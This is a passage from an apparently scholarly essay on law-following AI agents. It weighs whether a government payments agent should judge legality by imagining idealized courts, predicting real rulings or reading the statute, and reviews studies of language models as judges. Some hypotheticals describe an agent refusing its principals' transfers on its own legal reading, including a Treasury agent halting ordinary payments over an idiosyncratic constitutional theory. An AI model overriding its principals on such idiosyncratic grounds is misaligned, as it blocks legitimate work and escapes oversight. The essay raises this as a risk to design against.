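All three claims hold for errorless judges. The verdicts match by definition. The law comes first because the designer describes the judges by their knowledge of the law, and the reasoning is the same because the agent can reason only from the law.

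*Same reasoning* is also close to true for judges who are merely competent. One prompt in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tells a model that it is "an expert judge", gives it a strategy for interpreting a rule, and asks it to use that strategy to decide whether another AI's response complies with the rule. The model would have the same job if the prompt never mentioned a judge.

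Federal judges who predict how state courts would rule are in a similar position. Glassman compares state-court opinions to data and state law to the function that connects them. A federal judge has to decide for herself how to connect them. Glassman also accepts, at least roughly, that the judge finds state law the same way she finds federal law, by looking up precedents and working out what they imply.

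The remaining difference comes from facts about judges. An agent that predicts how judges would rule can use the fact that most of them distrust government agencies, while an agent that reads the statute has to ignore it. Each idealization of the court that removes such a fact brings the two ways of reasoning closer together.

### Describing good judges without mentioning the law

To avoid collapse, a defender of the test can try to describe the judges without legal terms, as honest, unbribed, experienced and fully briefed, and then let them decide.

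Legal Theory Lexicon's *Virtue Jurisprudence* (2004), a short guide by the law professor Lawrence Solum, gives a strong version of this idea. It lists faults that hardly anyone wants in a judge: corruption, cowardice, a hot temper, stupidity and foolishness. Solum then describes the corresponding virtues and defines a lawful decision as one that a judge with those virtues would characteristically make. Dworkin instead began with a standard for good decisions and then invented Hercules, a judge of superhuman ability who could meet it. If Solum is right that the good judge comes first, *law first* is false.

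This works best for the moral faults, since anyone can recognize cowardice without legal training. Stupidity is harder. Legal Theory Lexicon describes the worst cases as judges who "do not know what the rules of law are", and the designer can't check whether a judge knows the rules unless she knows them too. She could instead ask for twenty years on the bench, high exam marks and a habit of reading everything that either side cites. These facts about a career don't presuppose an answer in the spending case. But judges with excellent careers often disagree about statutes, and unless the law has no answer in any of those cases, some of them are mistaken. So the defender avoids step 4 but then faces step 3.

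Solum doesn't have to call these mistakes, because he defines a lawful decision as one a virtuous judge would characteristically make. But it would be odd for the judge herself to believe this, because if asked why the transfer was unlawful, she would point to the words "in a fiscal year" and not to her own good character.

The definition can also produce verdicts that a payments agent shouldn't copy. In *Virtue Jurisprudence*, Solum (2003) counts among his theory's strengths that it explains equity, the practice of departing from a rule because of the particular facts of a case. Suppose flood victims will go hungry unless the second $30 million goes out today. A wise judge might make an exception, and the imagined court would then call the transfer lawful even though the best reading of the statute forbids it. But an agent that followed this verdict would be making an exception to a spending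 limit, which Congress never gave it the power to do.

### Precedent and the arguments nobody made

Precedent and the parties' choice of arguments can keep even honest and able judges from announcing the best reading of the law. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who saw the core of a system of precedent as the requirement that judges sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. American courts also normally decide only the points that the parties raise. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), the Supreme Court threw out an appeals court's ruling because that court had introduced its own constitutional argument and invited outside groups to argue it.

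An imagined court with these limits will sometimes disagree with the best reading, so *same verdicts* is false for such a court. But not every disagreement is worth having. A real court may rule for the agency because the challenger forgot her best argument, but the designer has already excluded that case by stipulating able lawyers. The remaining source of disagreement is precedent.

Defenders of the best-interpretation standard can say that the law itself requires a trial judge to follow the Supreme Court. On that view, a trial judge who follows a bad precedent has read the law correctly, and the two standards again give the same answer.

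This is harder to say of the Supreme Court, which can overrule itself. In a passage from *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) that Caputo cites, the Court called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command". Suppose today's justices would keep the old precedent that misquotes the spending statute, mainly because agencies have relied on it for fifty years. The imagined court would then follow it for a reason unrelated to what Congress wrote. Under the best-interpretation standard, the agent would follow it only if fifty years of reliance is enough to make it law.

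Good judges may also depart from the reading they find most convincing because they aren't sure of it. Cox (2025) argues in *Super-Dicta* that uncertainty often changes the reasons for which a conscientious, rational judge decides, provided she is humble enough to recognize it. Suppose a judge thinks textualism is 40% likely to be the right way to read statutes, purposivism 35%, and following the government's past practice 25%. If textualism favors the agency and the other two favor the challenger, she thinks it 60% likely that the transfer is unlawful, so she rules against it. A judge who applied only the most likely theory would have allowed the transfer.

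An errorless judge would never face this problem, because she would know which theory was right. But an agent looking for the best reading could weigh the theories just as the uncertain judge does, so the example doesn't show that the two standards require different reasoning.

### Choices that no court has made

Under the best-interpretation standard, an action that falls into a gap in the law isn't unlawful, but a court that hears the case still has to rule for someone. When legal reasons don't settle the case, judges may have the authority to use other reasons, such as commercial custom or good policy. The losing party has little ground to object that the judge picked a side, since the other party could have objected in the same way. The imagined court can therefore rule against an action that no reading of the law forbids, which is another way *same verdicts* fails.

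An imagined court can't settle a question the way a real court does, by choosing a reading. If two friends agree to toss a coin for the last concert ticket but never toss it, neither has won the ticket. An agent can estimate which reading the judges would choose, but the estimate doesn't have the authority of an actual choice.

Solum's theory doesn't help here. Solum claims that it best accounts for lawful judicial disagreement, presumably because two virtuous judges can decide a case differently without either acting unlawfully. That is a sensible claim about judges, but the payments agent has to determine whether the *transfer* is lawful, and it can't do that from two lawful rulings that contradict each other.

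It is also possible, as Dworkin thought, that the law has no gaps. The legal realists attacked an older view on which judges find their answers in a complete body of law, and many people think they refuted it. In *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, Etchemendy (2021) argues that their criticism justified only a modest departure from that view. Etchemendy describes a form of realism on which judges do not make law and the law has no gaps, and argues that the realists could have defended most of their program without challenging much of the older view. If the law has no gaps, even the hard questions judges face have answers in the law, and the imagined court has no free choices to contribute.

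Kolt and colleagues point out that law is sometimes an incomplete guide, and make the more modest suggestion that AI systems could adapt judges' methods of reasoning to make sounder and safer decisions in new situations. An agent can do this without claiming that a court's imagined choice has made anything unlawful.

### Readings that real judges would accept

The designer can also limit the imagined judges to readings that real judges would accept. The Treasury agent that thinks paper money is unconstitutional would then have to keep making payments, however good its argument was. With this limit, the two standards differ whenever real judges would reject the best reading.

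Perhaps an agent looking for the best reading would drop such a theory anyway, because nearly every lawyer rejects it. But according to Houghton, in *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law*, legal experts typically resist changing their minds when those who disagree with them hold a different theory of interpretation. The law professors William Baude and Ryan Doerfler defend this habit. They argue that people with such different methods aren't epistemic peers (people whose judgment deserves about as much weight as one's own). Houghton disagrees and thinks lawyers should be more willing to admit that they don't know what the law requires.

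If Houghton is right, the Treasury agent should lose confidence in its theory even without imagining a court, and the limit to accepted readings adds little. If Baude and Doerfler are right, an originalist agent can disregard hundreds of judges because they aren't originalists, and only something like this limit would stop it. A designer who can't tell which side is right has a reason to include the limit in case Baude and Doerfler are.

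The designer also has to say when the real judges must accept a reading. If they must accept it before hearing any argument, the imagined court can never learn from a good one. If they need only accept it after reading the agent's brief, a very persuasive agent could persuade them to accept a bad reading. It is more sensible to let an equally able opponent reply first, but the designer is then relying on judges who can tell good legal arguments from bad ones, which moves her some way back toward the errorless judge.

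### Four cases

These replies allow for a partly idealized court, whose judges are honest, experienced, fully briefed and able to reach the merits. They follow real precedents and adopt only readings that real judges would accept. Four cases show where this court disagrees with its rivals. Somebody can sue in all but the spending case.

- An entrenched but mistaken precedent. The Supreme Court misquoted the spending statute fifty years ago and applied the limit to each transfer separately. Today's justices would keep the precedent. The agency wants to send the second $30 million.
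- Two equally good readings. The legal arguments about a payment are evenly balanced, but nine of the court's twelve judges would choose the stricter reading because they want Congress to control spending.
- A brilliant but unorthodox reading. The agent has found a historical argument that an ordinary payment is unlawful. The argument is correct, but no sitting judge would accept it.
- The spending case. The limit covers the year's total, the second $30 million breaks it, and nobody can sue.

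| Case | Actual-court prediction | Imagined court | Best reading | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched but mistaken precedent | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful, unless the precedent has become law | Best reading |
| Two equally good readings | Unlawful | Unlawful | Not unlawful | Best reading |
| Brilliant but unorthodox reading | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful | Best reading |
| Spending case | Lawful, or no answer | Unlawful | Unlawful | Actual-court prediction |

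In this table, the imagined court's verdict matches that of real courts when they can rule, and the best reading of the law when they can't. A much simpler rule would give the same four verdicts, which is to predict how real courts would rule where somebody can sue and otherwise follow the best reading.

We have to combine two of the cases to find a verdict that only the imagined court gives. Suppose nobody can sue, and an entrenched but mistaken precedent *forbids* a payment that the statute allows. Only an agent that imagines a court refuses to pay. An agent that predicts real courts pays because no court will hear the case. An agent that follows the best reading also pays, assuming the precedent hasn't become law, and so does an agent that uses the simpler rule.

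Equal treatment is a reason to refuse, because an agency whose contractors can sue has to obey the precedent even if it is mistaken. But someone who thinks mistaken precedents bind people only because courts enforce them will see no reason to follow one that no court will enforce.

The partly idealized court therefore preserves precedent and the range of arguments that working judges take seriously, and it applies both to officials whom nobody can sue.

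This can do terrible harm. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway cars for Black and white passengers. It didn't reject segregation in public schools until *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). In 1930, an agent that assigned children to schools by imagining how a competent court would rule would have segregated them, while an agent that followed the best reading of the law would have refused, if *Brown* was right about what the Constitution already required. That is open to argument, because *Brown* relied partly on how important public education had become by the 1950s. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. There would be very little disobedience if agents ran the schools and all followed entrenched precedents.

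### Choosing idealizations without the answers

The designer has to justify her choice of judges. If she could do that only by checking that they gave the right answers, she would already have the answers and wouldn't need the judges.

Some idealizations of a court can be justified without knowing how it should rule. A cook can tell that a scale with a sticking spring is unreliable without knowing how much the flour weighs, and the designer can likewise know that bribery makes rulings less reliable without knowing what the spending statute means. But repairing a scale makes sense only because the flour has a weight regardless of the reading. If the reading determined the weight, no scale could be wrong. A designer who excludes bribed judges to make the rulings more accurate has therefore accepted *law first*, which concedes a lot to the critics.

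A defender who rejects *law first* can compare law with color. We judge a coat's color in daylight and not under a red lamp, but many people would say that being blue just means looking blue to people with normal sight in good light. On this view, daylight is part of what we mean by color, not a way to detect some further fact about the coat. Perhaps a ruling by an unbribed judge who has heard both sides is similarly part of what we mean by law. Courts' own rules give this some support. American judges must step aside when they have a financial interest in a case, and they must normally hear both parties. The designer can copy these rules without taking a view about the transfer.

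Unfortunately, they don't cover the idealizations that, unlike daylight, lawyers disagree about, such as whether the judges should be textualists or how far they should defer to the agency.

The designer could also test her judges on cases whose answers everybody knows, and reject any judge who would allow the $5 billion transfer. This would screen out careless and corrupt judges, but it wouldn't help her choose between textualists and purposivists, who both get the easy cases right but disagree about hard ones. If she then picks textualists because she likes how they would rule on the transfer, she has decided the case herself.

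## Imagined rulings as evidence, and how well AI can predict them

A designer who no longer lets the imagined court define what is lawful can still use its predicted rulings as evidence. On this middle position, the best reading of the law determines whether a transfer is lawful, and a predicted ruling helps the agent find out what that reading is. Similarly, a second doctor's opinion can help a patient find out whether she is ill, but it doesn't make her ill.

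O'Keefe and colleagues allow for this position by accepting that predictions may guide action when the law is uncertain, even if Holmes was wrong about what law is. They don't say how much weight a prediction should get, or what an agent should do when a prediction conflicts with its own reading of the law.

### Combining a reading with a prediction

Suppose the payments agent has studied the spending statute and thinks it 70% likely that the second $30 million is unlawful. It then predicts that a competent court would rule against the payment. How much this prediction should change the agent's estimate depends on how often such a court decides questions like this one correctly, and how often the agent predicts the court's ruling correctly. Suppose the court is right 80% of the time and the agent's predictions are right 75% of the time, whether or not the payment is lawful.

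If the payment is unlawful, the agent predicts an adverse ruling when the court and the prediction are both right, or when both are wrong. The chance of that is 80% × 75% + 20% × 25%, or 65%. If the payment is lawful, the chance of predicting an adverse ruling is 35%. By Bayes' theorem, an agent that predicts an adverse ruling should multiply its original odds of 70 to 30 by 65/35, which gives a probability of about 81% that the payment is unlawful.

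The table compares this with a prediction that the court would allow the payment, and with a real court's ruling, treated only as evidence, on an identical limit at another agency.

| What the agent learns | Chance that the payment is unlawful |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own reading | 70% |
| It predicts that the court would forbid the payment | 81% |
| It predicts that the court would allow the payment | 56% |
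| A real court forbids an identical payment | 90% |
| A real court allows an identical payment | 37% |

A real ruling could change the agent's mind here, while a predicted one only makes it more or less confident.

The calculation holds only if the prediction adds new information, which has to come from facts about judges, such as how they have voted on similar limits. If the agent "predicts" the court by rereading the statute and assuming that judges would agree, updating on that prediction counts its own reading twice, so it should stay at 70%.

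Some facts about judges help predict their rulings but aren't evidence of what the law requires. Eliot (2020), in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, repeats a joke about a lawyer who has a judge followed to breakfast. The judge rules for plaintiffs 84% of the time on days he eats at McDonald's, and for defendants 90% of the time on days he eats at Dunkin' Donuts. The lawyer, who represents a plaintiff, argues that the judge had McDonald's this morning and must therefore rule for his client. Breakfast predicts the judge's rulings very well, but he would have eaten the same thing under a different statute, so his breakfast isn't evidence of what the statute requires.

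An agent that treats rulings as evidence also doesn't need a special rule against counting on a bribed judge. A bribed judge would rule the same way whether or not the transfer was lawful, so her ruling doesn't change the probability that it was lawful.

Knowing why the judges would rule a certain way can also make the predicted ruling worthless as evidence. If they would allow the payment only because an old precedent misquoted the statute, and the agent has the correct text, their ruling adds no evidence about what Congress wrote.

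The Treasury agent that thinks paper money is unconstitutional is a harder test. Suppose it is 90% confident in its reading, and knows that every court would uphold paper money. If there were only a 1% chance of courts all doing so when paper money was unconstitutional, and a 99% chance when it wasn't, the agent's confidence should fall from 90% to about 8%. But the agent might believe that modern judges are trained to ignore the founding-era sources, and raise the first figure from 1% to 50%. Its confidence would then fall only to about 82%, and it would stop making payments. So a designer who wants predicted rulings to restrain an unorthodox agent has to set an estimate of judges' reliability, or at least a lower limit on it, before the agent starts work, rather than leave that estimate to the agent.

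### When to refuse and when to ask

The agent can pay, refuse or ask a human. Suppose that a mistaken refusal does one unit of harm, an unlawful transfer does four, and asking does 0.2, mostly through delay. Suppose also that the human always answers correctly, which is optimistic. If the chance that the payment is unlawful is *p*, the expected harm is 4*p* from paying, 1 − *p* from refusing and 0.2 from asking. The agent should pay when *p* is below 5%, refuse when it is above 80%, and ask in between.

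Based only on its own reading of the statute, the agent estimates a 70% chance that the action is illegal, so it would ask. If it also predicts an adverse ruling, its estimate rises to 81% and it refuses. If it predicts a favorable ruling, its estimate falls to 56% and it asks. It refuses the $5 billion transfer and makes an ordinary payment well below the limit, both without asking anyone. Making ordinary payments without asking matters in practice. According to the workshop proceedings that Lawfare published, an agent that had to consult human lawyers about every legal question would be dramatically less efficient, which would make law-following AI much less attractive.

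These figures depend on what the payment is for. If the money buys food for flood victims, a day's delay may do nearly as much harm as a refusal, and asking loses most of its advantage unless somebody is on call to answer.

The human shouldn't be the official who wants the money moved. An independent lawyer would be better. The agent should send her its reading and its prediction separately so that she can see whether they conflict, and she should check the statute and the ledger herself. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, quotes him as saying that with AI systems "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

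### Statistical forecasts of the Supreme Court

The 75% accuracy in the example was invented, but researchers have measured how accurately models predict US Supreme Court decisions. Political scientists have been trying to predict these decisions with formulas since at least 1957. Eliot quotes the best-known recent attempt, by Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues, who built a statistical model covering about 28,000 case outcomes and 240,000 votes by individual justices from 1816 to 2015. For each case, the model used only data from before the decision. It predicted 70.2% of the outcomes and 71.9% of the votes correctly.

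That is less impressive than it sounds, because the Court reverses most of the cases it takes, so always guessing "reverse" would also do fairly well. Over the last century of the data, the model beat a simple benchmark of this kind by nearly 5%.

If predictions in the spending case were 70% accurate instead of 75%, an adverse prediction would put the probability of an adverse ruling at 79% instead of 81%. The agent would then ask a human rather than refuse.

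Legal experts don't always predict rulings better than a simple statistical model. For the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002, Andrew Martin and colleagues had a statistical model and a group of legal experts predict the outcome of every pending case before the Court decided it. The experts knew the facts and what individual justices had said in earlier cases, while the model used only a handful of crude features, such as which lower court the case came from. The model was right 75% of the time, and the experts were right 59% of the time.

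A payments agent can't use that model, because no lower court has ruled on the transfer. The model's success also doesn't show that its forecasts are good evidence of the law. If the identity of the lower court, for example, predicts the outcome mainly because the justices distrust that court, then the forecast is based partly on something other than the law.

Newer work tries to predict how individual judges would rule. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes training "specialist" models on the past decisions of identified judges and a "generalist" model on similar cases from many judges, then comparing their answers on the same case. If the specialists disagree, the choice of judge probably matters. The paper uses simulation on the grounds that recruiting real judges for controlled experiments has proven impractical, although Spamann and colleagues did recruit 299. A designer could use specialist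 models to estimate how a court's twelve judges would split. But each model needs many past decisions in similar cases, and no judge has decided many cases about transfer limits that nobody can enforce.

### Do language models predict judges or read the law?

Language models can predict a ruling without similar cases, by reading the statute and writing an opinion about it. An agent would probably predict rulings this way. Several experiments have compared such models with human judges, and in most of them the models followed the formal law more closely than the judges did.

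In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant didn't, so GPT-4o decided more like the law students in the same experiment than like the judges.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Neither approach worked, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had the AI model Claude write and then lightly edited. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

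In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) report six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, in cases where following a rule conflicted with doing justice. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the rules when told to do justice. The models were somewhat less formalistic when asked to predict judges' decisions instead of making their own, but they remained far more rigid than people.

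The two studies' findings on precedent seem to conflict, since precedent had little effect on the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments. Those models may have already been following the rule, which would leave little for a precedent to change. But the tasks were too different to rely on this explanation.

Ignoring sympathy doesn't make a model a worse guide to the law, and a designer who wanted a corrected judge would have removed sympathy anyway. But the agent's prediction may just restate its own reading of the law. If a model gives nearly the same answer to "is this transfer lawful?" and "how would judges rule on it?", the second answer adds almost no evidence. A rigid model would also fail to predict that judges might make an emergency exception for flood victims.

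Posner attributes this to AI systems learning law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out the motives and institutional pressures behind it. In his lecture he also described an experiment on deciding which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the governing rules consistently and without mistakes. Such models therefore look promising for interpreting the law, but they would have predicted the wrong ruling whenever the judges erred.

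Newer models are already in use and may be better at telling the two questions apart. A designer would have to repeat the experiments on the model her agent runs on.

### Agreement without reliability

Models also give less varied answers than people do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares the two on twenty-five questions about what is reasonable, a standard used in much of the law. The models' answers clustered tightly, while people's were spread out. The two groups' answers differed significantly on twenty-three questions, but the separation was very large on only four, and the models' typical answer often fell within the human range. Katz and Zamir likewise found far less variability in the models than in people.

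This matters because the agent needs a probability. If a court splits seven to five against the transfer, the agent should estimate a 58% chance that a single judge would forbid it. But a model that picks the majority side may predict an adverse ruling every time, so an agent that runs it a hundred times and counts the answers may conclude that such a ruling is certain.

A model that gives the same answer each time it is asked a question can still change that answer when somebody rephrases the question. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how models judge what a legal text means to an ordinary speaker of English, and found that changing the format of the question could drastically change a model's conclusion. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. If the payments agent asks itself the question in two ways and concludes that the limit "covers" the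 new payment but also that the payment is "permitted", its answers mostly reflect its sensitivity to wording.

Some lawyers and judges already use models for such questions. Posner mentions a federal appeals judge who asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticizes the answers from such experiments as "plausible-seeming".

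AI models have had mixed results on legal exams. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears public-procurement appeals. They averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. An examiner said of one answer that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another language model graded the answers, its marks diverged substantially from the examiners', so a second model may be a poor check on the first. By contrast, the workshop proceedings report that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on American law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 had earned no grade above a B in 2022. Polish procurement law is presumably rarer in training data than American contract law, and the Polish examiners expected a properly drafted judgment. Federal appropriations law may be closer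 to the Polish case, so models may do worse on it than the American grades suggest.

### Five models and fifty-six rules

If one model is unreliable, a designer might ask several and see whether they agree. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He and colleagues tried this with five openly available models and 56 rules from the written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. One rule, for example, requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The models judged whether a chatbot's responses in real conversations with people complied with each rule.

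For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For the rule about humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

He and colleagues measured disagreement by *entropy*, which for yes-or-no judgments is

> *D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of interpreters who find that the response complies. It is zero when everyone agrees. For five interpreters it is about 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

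They then tried to reduce the disagreement in two ways. First, they told all five models to interpret a rule by the same method. They tested twelve methods, taken from those lawyers use to interpret statutes, on the five most contested rules and 5,000 conversations. For every rule, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no method. But the number of methods that reduced disagreement varied by rule, from only a few to many.

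The second approach was to rewrite the rules. A single model played twelve interpreters, each with a different method, while another model suggested new wording for five rules they disagreed about. The best rewrites reduced average entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. Seven people checked whether the meaning had changed, and for each of these rewrites most saw no substantial change. Still, a rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that it must not "promote or condone" it. A response that doesn't mention torture satisfies the new version but arguably not the old one.

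Congress could use the second method on a draft statute. If a panel had split over the meaning of "transfer exceeding $50 million in a fiscal year", the drafters would have known to write "total transfers" instead.

The agent's designer can use the first method, but it can mislead her. If she tells all five models to read every limit as narrowly as the words allow, they may all agree that this one applies to each transfer separately, and they would probably be wrong. He and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting method improves consistency without guaranteeing that the result matches what the rulemaker intended. When given no method, all five models leaned toward broad readings on average, so even their natural agreement may partly reflect a shared tendency. The models were also judging chatbot responses under short, vague principles, so the study provides little direct evidence about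 statutes.

### Why a good record may not carry over

Even if a later model predicted 90% of decided cases correctly, an agent couldn't assume 90% accuracy in the spending case, partly because courts decide an unusual sample of legal disputes.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the classic explanation of which disputes reach judgment in 1984. Lawsuits are expensive, so two sides that expect the same result usually settle. The cases that reach judgment are mostly those where the sides' forecasts differ, and these tend to be close. In their simplest model, where both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs win about half of these cases whether the legal rule favors plaintiffs or defendants, because people take the rule into account when deciding which cases to fight.

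Testing a forecaster only on published judgments can make it look worse than it is. Suppose that out of 1,000 disputes, 900 are clear and settle, and 100 are close and go to judgment. A model that is right about 99% of the clear disputes and 60% of the close ones scores 60% on the published record, but 95% on all 1,000. A model trained only on the published record could instead look better than it is. It would have been trained on hardly any clear cases, and might give the agency a respectable chance of winning the dispute over the $5 billion transfer.

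Duties that nobody can enforce aren't a sample of either kind. The spending case stays out of court because no one has standing, however clear or unclear the statute is. Decided cases about government money also come from people who lost some of it, such as contractors and grant recipients, and judges may treat an agency differently when it has left somebody unpaid. So it's hard to say even whether a score on decided cases overstates or understates the payments agent's accuracy.

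The workshop proceedings cite Courtney Cox, the law professor who studies judges' uncertainty, as arguing that opinions are limited as data because judges often intentionally leave out part of the reasoning that led to the decision. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study may be an example, since their written reasons did not mention the defendant's character. A model that learns from opinions may therefore learn how judges justify rulings but not how they reach them.

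Published opinions can also make prediction look easier than it is. Researchers often define the task as predicting the result from "the facts of a case", but a judge usually writes down the facts after she has made up her mind, and stresses the ones that support her decision. If she plans to rule against the agency, her statement of facts will probably mention early on that $30 million had already left the account. The payments agent has to work from the ledger itself, without a judge having picked out the facts that matter.

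State courts eventually check *Erie* predictions, though Clerkin found that this took about eight years on average. In the spending case, there will never be a ruling to compare with the agent's prediction, so nobody would be able to tell its errors from its successes.

### Tests that could help

At the Cambridge workshop, the computer scientist Neel Guha listed questions to ask of any benchmark, including whether its inputs resemble real use and whether its answers may have leaked into the models' training data. Leakage is a problem with old court cases, because a model may reproduce an outcome from its training data instead of predicting it.

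*Sealed predictions* avoid the leak. A designer would collect legal questions that courts are about to decide for the first time, record the agent's probability for each, and keep the predictions secret until the rulings. The contest over the 2002 Supreme Court term worked roughly like this. Secrecy also helps because, as Eliot notes, some people worry that published forecasts could influence judges' decisions. The test needs many questions, because an agent that gets 70 out of 100 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 61% to 79%.

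Suppose the agent's prediction of a ruling differs from its own reading of the statute in 10 of 100 cases. Only those 10 can show whether predicting judges adds anything, because in the other 90 the agent would have given the same answer by reading the statute. If the prediction is more accurate than the reading in eight of the 10, that is some evidence that the agent knows something about judges. If the two never differ, the designer should give the prediction no weight.

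Even a perfect score on sealed predictions would cover only questions that somebody was able to litigate. Changing the rules on who may sue would allow a test closer to the spending case. If Congress let auditors challenge transfers, courts would soon answer questions that had never reached them, and a designer could compare those answers with predictions sealed beforehand. But Congress might allow challenges only over the limits it cared about most, leaving the rest untested.

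Panels of retired judges could decide questions that no court will hear. Each panel would get the statute, the ledger and full briefs from both sides, and would write reasons without seeing the agent's prediction. Putting the same question to several panels would test an agent's prediction that judges would split seven to five. The organizers could also include questions with obvious answers, such as the $5 billion transfer, to check that the panels were paying attention.

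The judges would have to work without AI tools, or at least without the model under test. Surveys that Posner cites suggest that most federal judges already use AI in some way. If a judge consults the model that made the prediction, the prediction looks more accurate, but her ruling is no longer independent evidence.

Retired judges would also know that no money depended on their answer and that no other court would follow it, so they might be bolder or lazier than they were on the bench. Those who volunteer may not be typical. If the judges agreed with the agent on every question, a designer could reasonably trust it to predict how such judges rule on unlitigated duties. But she would still be relying on the invented figure of 80% for how often they get the law right, because testing the agent's predictions cannot measure that.
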